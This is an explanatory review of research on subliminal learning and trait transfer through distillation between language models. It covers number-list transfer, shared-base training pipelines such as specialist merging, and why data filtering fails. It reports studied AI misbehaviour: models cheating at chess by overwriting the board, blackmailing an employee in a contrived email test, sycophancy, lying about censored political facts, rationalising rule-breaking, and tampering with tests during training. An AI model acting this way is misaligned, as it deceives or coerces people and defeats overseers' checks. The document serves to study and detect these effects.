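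Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original number experiment in *Beyond Owls*. They used a chess environment in which a model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They found a steering vector that made Qwen3.6-27B cheat in nearly every game, and had the steered model write 100,000 number lists. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model cheat.

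This is the strongest independent evidence that harmful behaviour can pass through numbers, but the students trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which give much more information than the numbers alone. Cheating in one game is also a narrow tendency, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't test whether these students lied or gave dangerous advice.

Vir and Bhatnagar report passing a harmful trait through sampled numbers alone, making GPT-2, a small model from 2019, sycophantic (agreeing with users' false statements) by training it on only 250 lists from a sycophantic teacher. This is weak evidence because they measured sycophancy with a small model that scores how similar two texts are, which may not distinguish agreeing from disagreeing in similar words, and because every student, including the controls, lost about 25% of its reasoning performance.

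### Skills

Harmful behaviour can require ability as well as inclination, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student could acquire a skill. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%. When LoRA changed only the attention layers (which move information between tokens) in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

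Training on the same answers did not raise the score of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which has a different base. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for its control. Direct training on the counting task raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill. This is stronger evidence for the shared-base condition than a null result in a model that can't learn the trait, but it covers only one pair of models.

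The student could already count letters a little, so training might only have brought out an existing skill. To test a new skill, the researchers taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no pretraining text could contain. They trained the student on word lists and ordinary answers with every digit removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the sampled text learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average.

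These skills cast doubt on the claim that subliminal learning always copies a steering vector. A vector trained directly on the random-network task matched the student on ordinary test inputs, but when every input was shifted by 0.5, the vector explained 11% of the variation and the student 29%. For letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% accuracy but failed completely on counts above ten, where the attention-only student still got 11.1% right. So a single vector seems to describe a preference well, but a skill less well.

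### Students that acquire a neighbouring trait

A student may also change in ways that a test for the teacher's own trait would miss. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability for all 30 answers changed. For a teacher trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they averaged

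$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

over ten questions $q$. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 evaluations, and in 56.4% a trait from the same group did, such as another shade of the same hue.

Because the measure is a ratio, a very unlikely answer can show a large gain and still be unlikely, but the result held when the researchers ranked answers by their final probabilities. The broad shift also appeared earlier in training than the differences between related traits. All of these experiments tested preferences, using teacher and student models that shared a base. If harmful traits behave similarly, a teacher that flatters users might produce a student that misleads them in other ways, and a developer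 who tested only for flattery would underestimate the transfer.

### Is misalignment easier or harder to pass on?

There are good reasons to expect misalignment to pass easily. Askin and colleagues cite evidence that harmful fine-tuning moves a model towards general misalignment more readily than towards one narrow behaviour, and that general misalignment corresponds to a few directions in the model's activations. This is close to the kind of trait the steering-vector account requires. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a student acquires a simple change more readily than a complicated one. Misalignment tests are also broader than owl tests, which count only owls. They count any harmful answer, even if the student's form of harm differs somewhat from the teacher's.

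The main reason to expect the opposite is that misaligned teachers usually have a weaker trait to pass on. A system prompt can make a model name cats almost every time, whereas training on insecure code makes many models no worse and others harmful only some of the time. In Askin and colleagues' results, students also misbehaved more when their teachers did. Llama teachers trained on bad tutoring misbehaved in 69.4% of answers and their text-trained students in 41.5%, while teachers trained on bad summaries misbehaved in 22.7% and their students in 15.4%. Safety training may also make models resist misalignment. Aligned teachers restored students' alignment almost completely, but misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment.

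The strength of the trait in the teacher probably matters more than whether the trait is harmful. A strongly misaligned teacher should pass on its behaviour about as readily as a cat-loving one, as the chess experiment suggests. But no one has yet matched a misaligned teacher and a cat-loving teacher for strength of trait and compared their students on the same number lists. Until someone does, a low rate of harmful answers in a student might only mean that its teacher was mildly misaligned.

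## Which real training pipelines give teacher and student the same base model?

Teacher and student have the same base model in two common pipelines. In one, developers train several specialists from one checkpoint and merge them back into it. In the other, they train a model to imitate its own earlier checkpoints. The base models usually differ when a small model learns from a larger one, or from another company's model. Many models go through several of these pipelines, so teacher and student may share a base model at only some stages of training.

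### One model with many teachers

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) documents almost the whole range of teacher-student pairings in a single release. Nemotron 3.5 Super is an open model with 120 billion weights. NVIDIA started from the base weights of its predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super, and trained them on a trillion tokens to match the probabilities of a larger model, Ultra 3 Base. It then fine-tuned the result on answers from other companies' models: Kimi K3 for maths and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for mathematical proofs, GLM-5.2 for competitive programming, and various Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models for chat. Next came reinforcement learning, which makes the model's high-scoring attempts at tasks more likely. After 120 steps of this, NVIDIA copied the model several times, trained each copy further as a specialist in an area such as software agents, reasoning or chat, and distilled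 the specialists back into the checkpoint they came from.

Of all these teachers, only the specialists start from the same base model as their student. A quirk from Kimi K3's answers would reach the model earlier and every specialist would inherit it, so merging would neither add nor remove it. But merging can add a habit that one specialist picks up during its own reinforcement learning. If the software specialist learned to pass tests by tampering with them, the merged model might learn that habit along with the coding skill.

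### Merging specialists

DeepSeek replaced a stage of reinforcement learning with this kind of merging. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the method avoids the loss of quality that often results from averaging weights or training one model on every goal at once. More than ten specialist models taught DeepSeek's final model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. NVIDIA had already added the method to its training recipe in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

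*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) sets out a general recipe. Let $\theta_s$ be a checkpoint of the student. The developer copies it $K$ times and trains each copy for one capability, so the weights of specialist $k$ are

$$\phi_k = \theta_s + \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is everything that specialist's training changed. The student then learns from specialist $k$'s probabilities on prompts for capability $k$. If the student starts at $\theta_s$, as NVIDIA's does, this is the situation that the gradient argument describes. It fits the argument better than the usual number experiment, where a system prompt stands in for the change in weights. The fit is still imperfect, because the argument assumes a small $\Delta_k$ and specialists can train for a long time.

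NVIDIA's merge took only 70 steps and about 56,000 of the student's own responses. But a response can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a teacher corrects the student at each one, so the student received far more signal than 10,000 short number lists contain. That was enough to transfer skills, and the training objective applies equally to skills and habits. However, NVIDIA sent 5% to 10% of the prompts to a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, which limits changes on tasks that no specialist covers.

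The recipes also differ in how much of the teacher's output they use to train the student. DeepSeek and the Solar developers use the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while Motif uses only the probability the teacher gave to the token the student wrote. With full probabilities, a trait can pass between unrelated models through the probabilities of the words that name it, as Tang and colleagues found for animals. A common ancestor therefore probably matters less in DeepSeek's recipe than in one that gives the student only text.

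Developers can also merge several models' capabilities by training a student on text the teachers write. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on teachers' answers works better than earlier comparisons suggested when it is properly tuned. In the one setting where the specialists came from the student's own starting checkpoint, keeping only correct or successful answers added another 7 percentage points. A developer who used this method there would be doing hard-label distillation with a shared base, as in the original experiments, and would be filtering for correctness rather than for traits.

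When specialists share a base model, a developer may be able to merge them without training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computes the merged weights layer by layer, matching each layer as closely as possible to the specialists' layers on a few hundred of their own answers. This isn't subliminal learning, since no student trains. But the merged model would probably still inherit the specialists' quirks, because it directly approximates their internal computations.

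### Earlier versions of the same model

The clearest case of a model learning from its own earlier checkpoints is GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to *GLM-5* (2026), training for one goal after another can erode skills from earlier stages. To counter this, the developers use the last checkpoint from each earlier stage as a teacher in the final stage, on prompts from that earlier stage.

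A teacher of this kind could bring back more than skills. Let $\theta_A$ be the earlier checkpoint and $\theta_B$ the later one, from which the student starts. The teacher's weights are then $\theta_B + (\theta_A - \theta_B)$, so the teacher differs from the student by the later training in reverse. By the gradient argument, the student's first step satisfies

$$\Delta_S\cdot(\theta_A-\theta_B) \ge 0$$

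to first order, which means that it never points away from the earlier checkpoint. Suppose the later training had cured the model of flattering its users. Distilling from the older checkpoint on maths problems could then restore some of the flattery, although no maths answer contains any. This is only an inference from a first-order argument, and the two checkpoints may be too far apart for it to hold.

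Customers of a hosted model can also give teacher and student the same base model without access to its weights. They collect the model's answers, then pay the provider to fine-tune that model on them. The best-documented example comes from the original subliminal learning experiments, which used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano. If the provider updates the model between the two steps, teacher and student may no longer match exactly.

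Sibling releases such as OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think are a slightly weaker case, because they share a base but had different fine-tuning. In the prediction test by Blank and colleagues, Instruct's steering vectors cut Instruct's loss by 61.3% on its own prose and 57.3% on Think's, so the siblings represent these traits in much the same way. Training one sibling on numbers the other generated would be a better test of whether traits pass between them.

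### Pruned students

Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting parts of it, such as whole layers. The developer then usually distils a teacher into the smaller network to recover lost performance. If the teacher is the original network, the student starts with only some of the teacher's weights.

Theory doesn't settle whether that is enough. Kitkana and Arora note that distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher, and that a student should acquire the teacher's traits if it starts close enough. How close a pruned network is to the teacher depends on what the developer deletes. Removing layers leaves the output layer intact, and in the toy digit-reading network a student with one fewer hidden layer could still acquire the teacher's ability. Narrowing every layer removes coordinates from the activations, so the teacher's steering vector no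 longer has an exact counterpart in the student. No published number experiment seems to have used a pruned language model.

Developers who prune a model do not always use the original as the teacher. *X-AuT* (2026) pruned the audio encoder of a speech model and compared two teachers: the student's unpruned parent, with 0.6 billion weights, and a larger model with 1.7 billion. The student's average error was 8.45% with the parent and 5.55% with the larger model, and it was lower with the larger model on all ten benchmarks. Speech encoders differ from chat assistants, but the result gives developers a practical reason to choose a teacher with a different base. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites several projects that prune and distil language models, so language model developers face the same choice.

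Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the smaller of NVIDIA's two models, inherits only part of its weights from its teacher. Its main network started from Nano 3 Base and learned from Super 3 Base, a larger model. NVIDIA made Lightning's drafting head, which guesses several tokens ahead to speed up writing, by pruning the teacher's head. The main network checks the guesses, so the inherited weights should have little effect on what Lightning writes.

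### Larger teachers and other companies' models

Two models of different sizes can't have the same weights, so a small model that learns from a larger one has a different base, unless it was made by pruning the larger one. Such pairs are very common. The survey of on-policy distillation lists Qwen3, whose smaller models learn from larger Qwen models. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a different initialization.

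A student trained on the outputs of another company's model also usually has a different base from its teacher. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, the Think models were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the maths and code answers, and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers for chat and safety.

But the condition applies to each teacher-student pair, and developers can train new students on an existing dataset. OLMo 3 and QwQ-32B have different bases, but Alibaba built QwQ-32B on Qwen2.5-32B. A developer who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same public QwQ-32B answers would therefore meet the condition, perhaps without noticing.

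| Pipeline | Documented example | What teacher and student share | Same base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging specialists | Nemotron 3.5 Super | All weights up to the point where the specialists branched off | Yes |
| Learning from earlier checkpoints | GLM-5 | Pretraining and the early stages of fine-tuning | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a hosted model on its own outputs | GPT-4.1 nano, in research | Everything, unless the provider has updated the model | Yes |
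| Training one sibling on another's outputs | OLMo-3 Instruct and Think are siblings, but tests compared only their steering vectors | Pretrained weights | Yes |
| Pruning the teacher, then distilling it | The parent-taught version of *X-AuT* | Some of the teacher's weights | Partly |
| Training a small model on a larger one's outputs | Qwen3; Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in research | Usually the developer, and often similar data | No |
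| Training on another company's model | OLMo 3, taught by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Some public text | No, unless both started from the same open model |

### What developers disclose

NVIDIA and the Allen Institute name the models that wrote their training answers. Other developers disclose less. DeepSeek, for example, explains how it trained and merged the specialists during post-training, but not where the examples for their initial fine-tuning came from.

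*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't name a teacher or a source of synthetic data, but Gemma 4 probably had a teacher. The report describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to that of Gemma 3, which used distillation in both pretraining and instruction tuning according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper by outside users of Gemma 3. Another clue is that Google filtered out "mistaken self-identification data", presumably answers in which a model gives the wrong name for itself. The OLMo team removed such answers because other companies' models had written them.

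An outsider can't tell from this whether Gemma 4 meets the condition. Teacher and student would share a base if the teacher was an earlier fine-tuned version of the same Gemma 4 model, but not if it was a larger Gemini model.

### Why "one model family" is too loose

Other model families besides GPT-4.1 also have several bases. Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, and Google trained the 12-billion-weight version from scratch with a new design. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, separately from V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that, despite the shared family name, traits would pass less easily through number lists between V4-Flash and V4-Pro than between copies of either one, since the preference for cats didn't pass from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to any other size.

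*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) makes a better distinction. Its students start from Qwen3-8B, and it distinguishes between specialists trained from that same base and "external" teachers, which include Qwen3-32B, although all of them belong to the Qwen3 family. The external teachers needed a compatible vocabulary because training compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token. This requirement pushes developers towards teachers from the student's family, which makes the pairs look more closely related than they are.

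Models with different family names can also share a base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has DeepSeek's name, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text from R1. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, their products share a base.

Version numbers are also a poor guide to how closely two models are related. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B is OLMo 3 Think 32B with reinforcement learning extended from 750 to 2,300 steps, so the two share nearly all their training. Nemotron 3.5 Super also started from its predecessor's base weights, but it was then trained on more than a trillion further tokens. In Pythia, preferences passed better between copies from nearby points in pretraining. So if NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on its predecessor's outputs, transfer would probably be weaker than between two copies of the same model, but it is hard to guess by how much.

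## Do traits also pass between different models through ordinary text?

Traits can pass between unrelated models through ordinary text, and the effect can be much larger than the few percentage points typical of number lists. In 2026, researchers reported this for blackmail, despair and political censorship in models trained on another model's answers to everyday requests, the kind of data developers train on. They call such a trait hereditary if the student model still acquires it after the developer has removed the examples of it.

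Whether this counts as subliminal learning is disputed. Most of the evidence suggests it doesn't, because the answers probably contain faint clues that any model could learn from.

### Gemini's hereditary traits

Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind wanted to know why developers often can't remove a behaviour by filtering it out of the fine-tuning data. They chose three behaviours that Gemini 3 Flash showed after fine-tuning but other models didn't.

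One trait was negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a judge model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. Another was doubt about the date. Gemini sometimes questioned whether the year was 2026, so the researchers used 800 prompts to have it summarise documents from that year and counted its expressions of doubt. The last was blackmail, in a highly contrived test where a model handling a company's email can use an employee's affair as leverage.

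Several explanations were possible. Pretraining might have fixed a trait so firmly that any fine-tuning would bring it out. The fine-tuning prompts might have caused it, for example by never covering the situations where it appears. Or the answers might have caused it. A filter could have missed mild examples, subliminal learning could have occurred, or the answers could together have suggested a character that the student adopted, including traits that no example shows.

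To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the student and the prompts fixed and changed only who wrote the answers. They drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each answer all of them. The answers OLMo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, made a fourth dataset. The researchers then trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each dataset.

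The student blackmailed and doubted the date after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on the OLMo answers. Since the base model and the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low where their teachers did, so an oddity in the OLMo answers can't explain the result.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with OLMo's, almost regardless of which teacher answered them. The source is therefore probably Gemini's own prompts, or frustrated answers that Gemini gives only to those prompts. Pretraining seems to matter too, because an OLMo base model trained on the OLMo answers scored much lower than the Gemini base model trained on the same data.

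The contrast also weakens one version of the character explanation, in which the student learns that it is Gemini and takes on the traits associated with Gemini in its pretraining text. If so, the three traits should have appeared and disappeared together.

OLMo's low blackmail score is weak evidence about its character, because the fine-tuned OLMo almost never noted in its reasoning that blackmail was possible, and the researchers think it probably isn't capable enough. This doesn't affect the main comparison, where the student was always Gemini 3 Flash. Flash trained on the OLMo answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than Flash given other training, and it was the least likely to act on it.

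### Deleting examples and replacing them

To find which answers were responsible, the researchers first mixed the two datasets at random, taking Gemini's answer to some prompts and the OLMo answer to the rest. Doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail appeared with a smaller share of Gemini answers, though those results were noisier. This is mild evidence that many answers each contribute a little.

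Next they guessed which kinds of prompt might matter. A judge model picked out the prompts where either answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000), involved roleplay (540), refused the request (210) or raised the possibility of being in a simulation (2,327). For most groups, they trained four students, varying the answers inside and outside the group.

The prompts with dates controlled doubt about the date, and the prompts with roleplay controlled blackmail.

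| Answers to the group that mattered | Answers to all other prompts | Did the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes, about as much as with nothing deleted |
| Deleted | OLMo's | No |

Engels and Nanda call these groups sufficient and necessary, but they are necessary only in a limited sense. Gemini's answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait when the answers to the rest came from OLMo's teachers. But a student that never saw those prompts still acquired the trait from Gemini's other answers. Only training on different answers to those same prompts removed the trait.

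A likely reason is that deletion removes the examples the student needs. If no example shows how to treat a document from 2026, the student generalises from the remaining data, which comes from a teacher that treats such dates as doubtful. The OLMo answers replace the missing examples with ones from teachers that don't pass on the habit. The researchers say that neighbouring behaviour leaks in when they delete examples, but they aren't sure whether it comes from an inferred character or from milder versions of the trait.

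The proposed explanation for the blackmail result is that Gemini readily plays a part. The test puts the model in a drama with an obvious plot, and a student that has learned to commit to roles follows that plot. A filter for blackmail would probably not remove a lively answer to a request for a detective story.

Blackmail also seems to have more than one source, since almost every group tested changed the blackmail rate. One group was Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that either Gemini or an OLMo teacher had refused. These answers raised the rate even though they made up less than 1% of the data.

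### The case against subliminal learning

Google DeepMind rules out subliminal learning mainly because the traits passed between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have different initializations. It also points out that students doubted the date less than the teachers did but blackmailed more, so the students weren't simply copying their teachers.

The different initializations are good but not conclusive evidence, because preferences have also passed weakly through numbers between models with different starting weights. Two Gemini models may also have been pretrained on much of the same text, which outsiders can't check. The uneven copying is weaker evidence, since number lists also pass on only some preferences.

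The replacement experiments seem more persuasive. Replacing one answer in 20 removed the blackmail, but if every answer had carried a little of a hidden signal, this should have barely weakened the signal. The answers that mattered also had a recognisable connection to the trait. Dates were connected to doubt about the date, and roleplay to a test that resembles a play. Subliminal learning, by definition, needs data with no such connection. But nobody has yet identified what the remaining answers carried when the researchers deleted the important ones.

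A student can also acquire a trait from data that hardly displays it, even when the trait doesn't come from a particular teacher. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They used four kinds of method to find the examples responsible, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

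Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". After Rosser and Lee removed the top 10%, the model told people that their feelings were valid as often as before. Stripping the bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce bold text in the answers either. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

Their methods did work when the cause was known and concentrated. In a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, a judge model found 97.3% of the bad advice. Removing what it flagged cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing half the data at random cut it only to 13.9%.

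Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned to play a typical chat assistant late in pretraining, from data that included reasoning and instruction-following examples, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this assistant out. This can't explain Gemini's blackmail, which depended on which teacher wrote the answers. But because fine-tuning alone may bring out a trait, a trait surviving a filter isn't enough to show that the student inherited it from its teacher. A researcher also has to show that a student trained on another teacher's answers to the same prompts lacks the trait.

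### The same effect in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini experiment, but Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the steering-vector study, built a version with open models. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports that in his version negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship all passed between models through distillation, and could do so even after filtering had removed the obvious examples.

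A teacher model with the trait answered 20,000 prompts sampled from the same distribution as OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. A student from a different model family then trained on the answers for one pass with LoRA. Using a different family mostly rules out subliminal learning.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Google's Gemma-3-27B, which becomes despondent when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every example that a judge model scored at 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion, which was about 1,000 of the 20,000. He then trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on the rest. The student still showed more negative emotion than a student of Llama-3.1-70B did. Its negative emotion was milder than Gemma's, but in one reply it wrote "My mind is going around the drain".

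Stricter filtering barely helped. Combining several judging passes removed almost twice as many examples, but the student's average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, within the variation between runs. Of the extra examples removed, 93% had scored 2 or lower on every pass, so the judge was mostly finding borderline cases, while the signal came from the answers it left in.

Conmy also considered whether Qwen was despondent because it had learned from the answers that it was Gemma and had read in pretraining that Gemma gets depressed. Without the answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as despondent. The length of the student's replies didn't explain the difference either.

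For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmails in nearly every run when the scenario gives it a goal that conflicts with the company's. The student was Nemotron-3-Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight chat model.

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 4.7% |
| Nemotron trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Nemotron trained after deletion of the roleplay prompts | 26.2% |
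| Nemotron trained with the roleplay prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the replacement answers | 2.0% |

The roleplay prompts made up 844 of the 20,000 prompts, or 4.2%. As with Gemini, deleting them had no effect, but replacing their answers with ones from a teacher that rarely blackmails removed most of the increase. The three Nemotron students trained on all of Gemma's answers, each with a different random seed, blackmailed in 21% to 31% of runs, so the rise from 4.7% is unlikely to be noise. Conmy compared these students with the untrained Nemotron, but a student trained entirely on a harmless teacher's answers would have been a stricter control. The student with the replaced roleplay answers comes fairly close to one, since it trained on the same prompts and mostly the same text.

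The third trait was censorship about China. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs, Qwen3.5-9B refuses to answer or repeats official positions, and a judge model rated it as actively lying about 44% of the time. Conmy had it answer the 20,000 general prompts and removed the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China. A base Llama-3.2-3B trained on the rest denied about 35% of the documented facts in 90 test questions, compared with about 1% before training.

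This result is striking because almost nothing in the data was about China. But some of the 35% may reflect ignorance. Before fine-tuning, the Llama student was a base model with only three billion weights, and training it to answer like an assistant might lead it to deny facts it doesn't know, whoever the teacher was. Training a Llama student on a more honest teacher's answers to the same general prompts would show how much of the denial came from Qwen. There may also be a more ordinary explanation, as early follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggests that Qwen's answers on politics in general could be responsible.

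Conmy also added 660 prompts about China to the training data. With Qwen's answers, the student denied 48% of the facts, close to the teacher's rate. With answers from Gemma-3-27B, which is more honest on this subject, the rate fell to about 5%. So a few direct answers outweighed any effect of the 20,000 indirect ones, as replacement answers did for blackmail.

### Failed transfers

Several attempts failed. After training on Gemma's answers, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, although Gemma itself blackmailed in almost all of them. Qwen did engage with the scenario. In one run, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent a message about strategy. Conmy wondered whether Nemotron's earlier training as a chat model had made it better at using tools, but both students used them inconsistently. Nemotron may also have been easier to push toward blackmail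 because it already blackmailed occasionally.

Llama-3.2-3B didn't acquire the blackmail trait either, blackmailing in at most 3% of runs. But it was too small to handle the scenario. In one version of the test it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of all the characters, and in another almost half of its responses turned into gibberish. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether the answers carried the trait.

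Conmy couldn't test whether doubt about the date passes between models. None of the Gemma and Gemini models, including three recent Gemini models used as a check on the test, expressed any doubt when summarising 64 documents from 2026. Either the models lacked the trait or the test was too weak to detect it.

The censorship result also has a counterexample. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 76 questions sensitive in China, each paired with a matched control. DeepSeek scored 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions. Students trained on its outputs improved at financial reasoning but stayed about as uncensored as the American model they started from.

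Yu and colleagues work for the company CTGT, which released its distilled finance model along with the study and so had an interest in showing that Chinese teachers are safe to use. The two results needn't conflict. Yu's training data was about finance, whereas Conmy's covered the full range of requests that a chat assistant receives, including politics. Conmy's Llama was also a base model with no settled way of answering political questions, so it may have picked up Qwen's habits more easily.

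Habits of reasoning can also pass between model families. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher based on Qwen3.5-9B. It had been trained to favour gambles, and it sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Students built on Qwen, Gemma and Llama all became motivated reasoners after training on its outputs. The Qwen students could learn to rationalise breaking a rule even when their training dilemmas allowed either choice, so no answer broke a rule.

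This experiment seems the easiest of the group to explain. Koghuashvili's student models trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers, and a careful reader might notice that the reasoning always favors the gamble. A filter that checks only whether an answer breaks a rule would not remove any of that reasoning.

### Faint meaning or a private signal?

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a preference can also pass between model families through prose, even after filtering. Researchers disagree about what to call such effects and whether they have the same cause as the result of the number experiment.

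Some call this transfer between models *subtle generalization* and would reserve "subliminal learning" for transfer that doesn't cross models. They think the text carries a meaning too faint for the filter to catch. For example, prose that often mentions rain and fish and chips can favour Britain without naming it, and any model that has read enough human writing will have learned the association. In the number experiment, by contrast, the association between a number and an owl exists only inside one network.

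Others doubt that these are separate mechanisms. Each training example shifts the student's weights slightly, and unrelated shifts mostly cancel out. But if many examples shift the weights slightly towards the same trait, those shifts add up, whether the examples' association with the trait is real or accidental.

Both sides seem partly right under the one-step formula from the gradient argument, which multiplies the student's link between trait and input by the teacher's. If the trait is loving owls and the input is a list of numbers, each network's link is accidental, and the product is reliably positive only when the two networks are nearly the same. If the trait is fondness for Britain and the input is a recipe for fish and chips, both networks have learned the link from human text. Both links should then be positive whatever weights the models started from, so the trait should not need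 a shared base to pass between them.

The formula also suggests that the two kinds of link can operate together, so a teacher's prose could pass on a trait to any student through its meaning, and do so somewhat more strongly if the student has the same base. The Gemini experiment and Conmy's main experiments used only students whose base differed from the teacher's, so they can't show how much a shared base would add.

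Most of the direct evidence favours the explanation that traits pass between model families through faint meaning in the text. Feng and colleagues describe the mechanism as debated, but report that follow-up studies found traces of the preference in the filtered prose, and that people and judge models could often identify it by reading. They say their own results agree with Conmy and with Casademunt and colleagues, who separately attribute the cross-family transfer to these traces. By contrast, when Blank and colleagues used number lists, which can carry much less meaning, preferences didn't pass between OLMo and Qwen.

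The student seems to learn in a similar way in both cases. Feng and colleagues found that low-rank adapters and penalties on the size of the update strengthened transfer through both prose and numbers, although rank had a milder effect for prose. A student may therefore favour simple, general changes whether the signal is meaningful or accidental. Feng and colleagues avoid choosing between the names by using another research group's broader term, *covert influence*, for any case where a student acquires a bias from data that shows little or no trace of it.

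The character explanation complicates this division. An answer might contain no clue about blackmail or China but still contain one about what sort of assistant wrote it, and the student might then acquire every trait it associates with that sort of assistant. The clue would still have a meaning that other models could learn from. A person would find it much harder to recognise, because they would have to know which traits go together in the student.

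### Why the difference matters for detection

If the signal is faint meaning, a developer can look for it with any sufficiently good model, even one unrelated to the teacher or the student, and better models should detect it better. Rosser and colleagues report identifying the hidden preference in prose datasets with a method that doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for.

Hidden preferences are still hard to detect by reading the data. In one informal test, Claude Opus 4.5 received a thousand examples from each of five filtered datasets, along with an explanation of how hidden preferences pass through prose. It identified three of the five preferences. When another researcher gave Claude those three datasets and asked only whether someone had tampered with them, without explaining the effect, it got one right. For the New York City dataset, it suspected an attempt to make the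 model hallucinate.

A developer also has to know what to search for. In the Gemini experiment, a perfect search for blackmail would have missed the roleplay answers, which the researchers found only by guessing at the connection. Conmy doubts that AI models searching alone would reliably make such guesses, because the property that matters in the data can be related to the unwanted behaviour without resembling it.

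If the signal is private to one network, a monitor built on another base model can't detect it. Even the teacher's own model may not help, since it couldn't pick out the numbers that went with the trait. The practical test would be to train a student with the same base and examine its behaviour. But a private signal puts fewer models at risk, because a developer could largely avoid it by choosing a teacher with a different base. That isn't possible when merging specialist models or distilling from earlier checkpoints. Changing the teacher's base also doesn't protect against traits carried by faint meaning in the text.

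Training an unrelated student on the same data can help show whether the signal is one that many models can learn or one that only models with the teacher's starting weights can pick up. If the student strongly acquires the trait, the signal is probably the first kind, and it is worth searching the text for meaning. If it doesn't, the signal may be the second kind, or the student may just be a poor learner of that trait. A developer who had tried only Qwen would have concluded that Gemma's answers carried no blackmail signal, but the same answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate more than fivefold.

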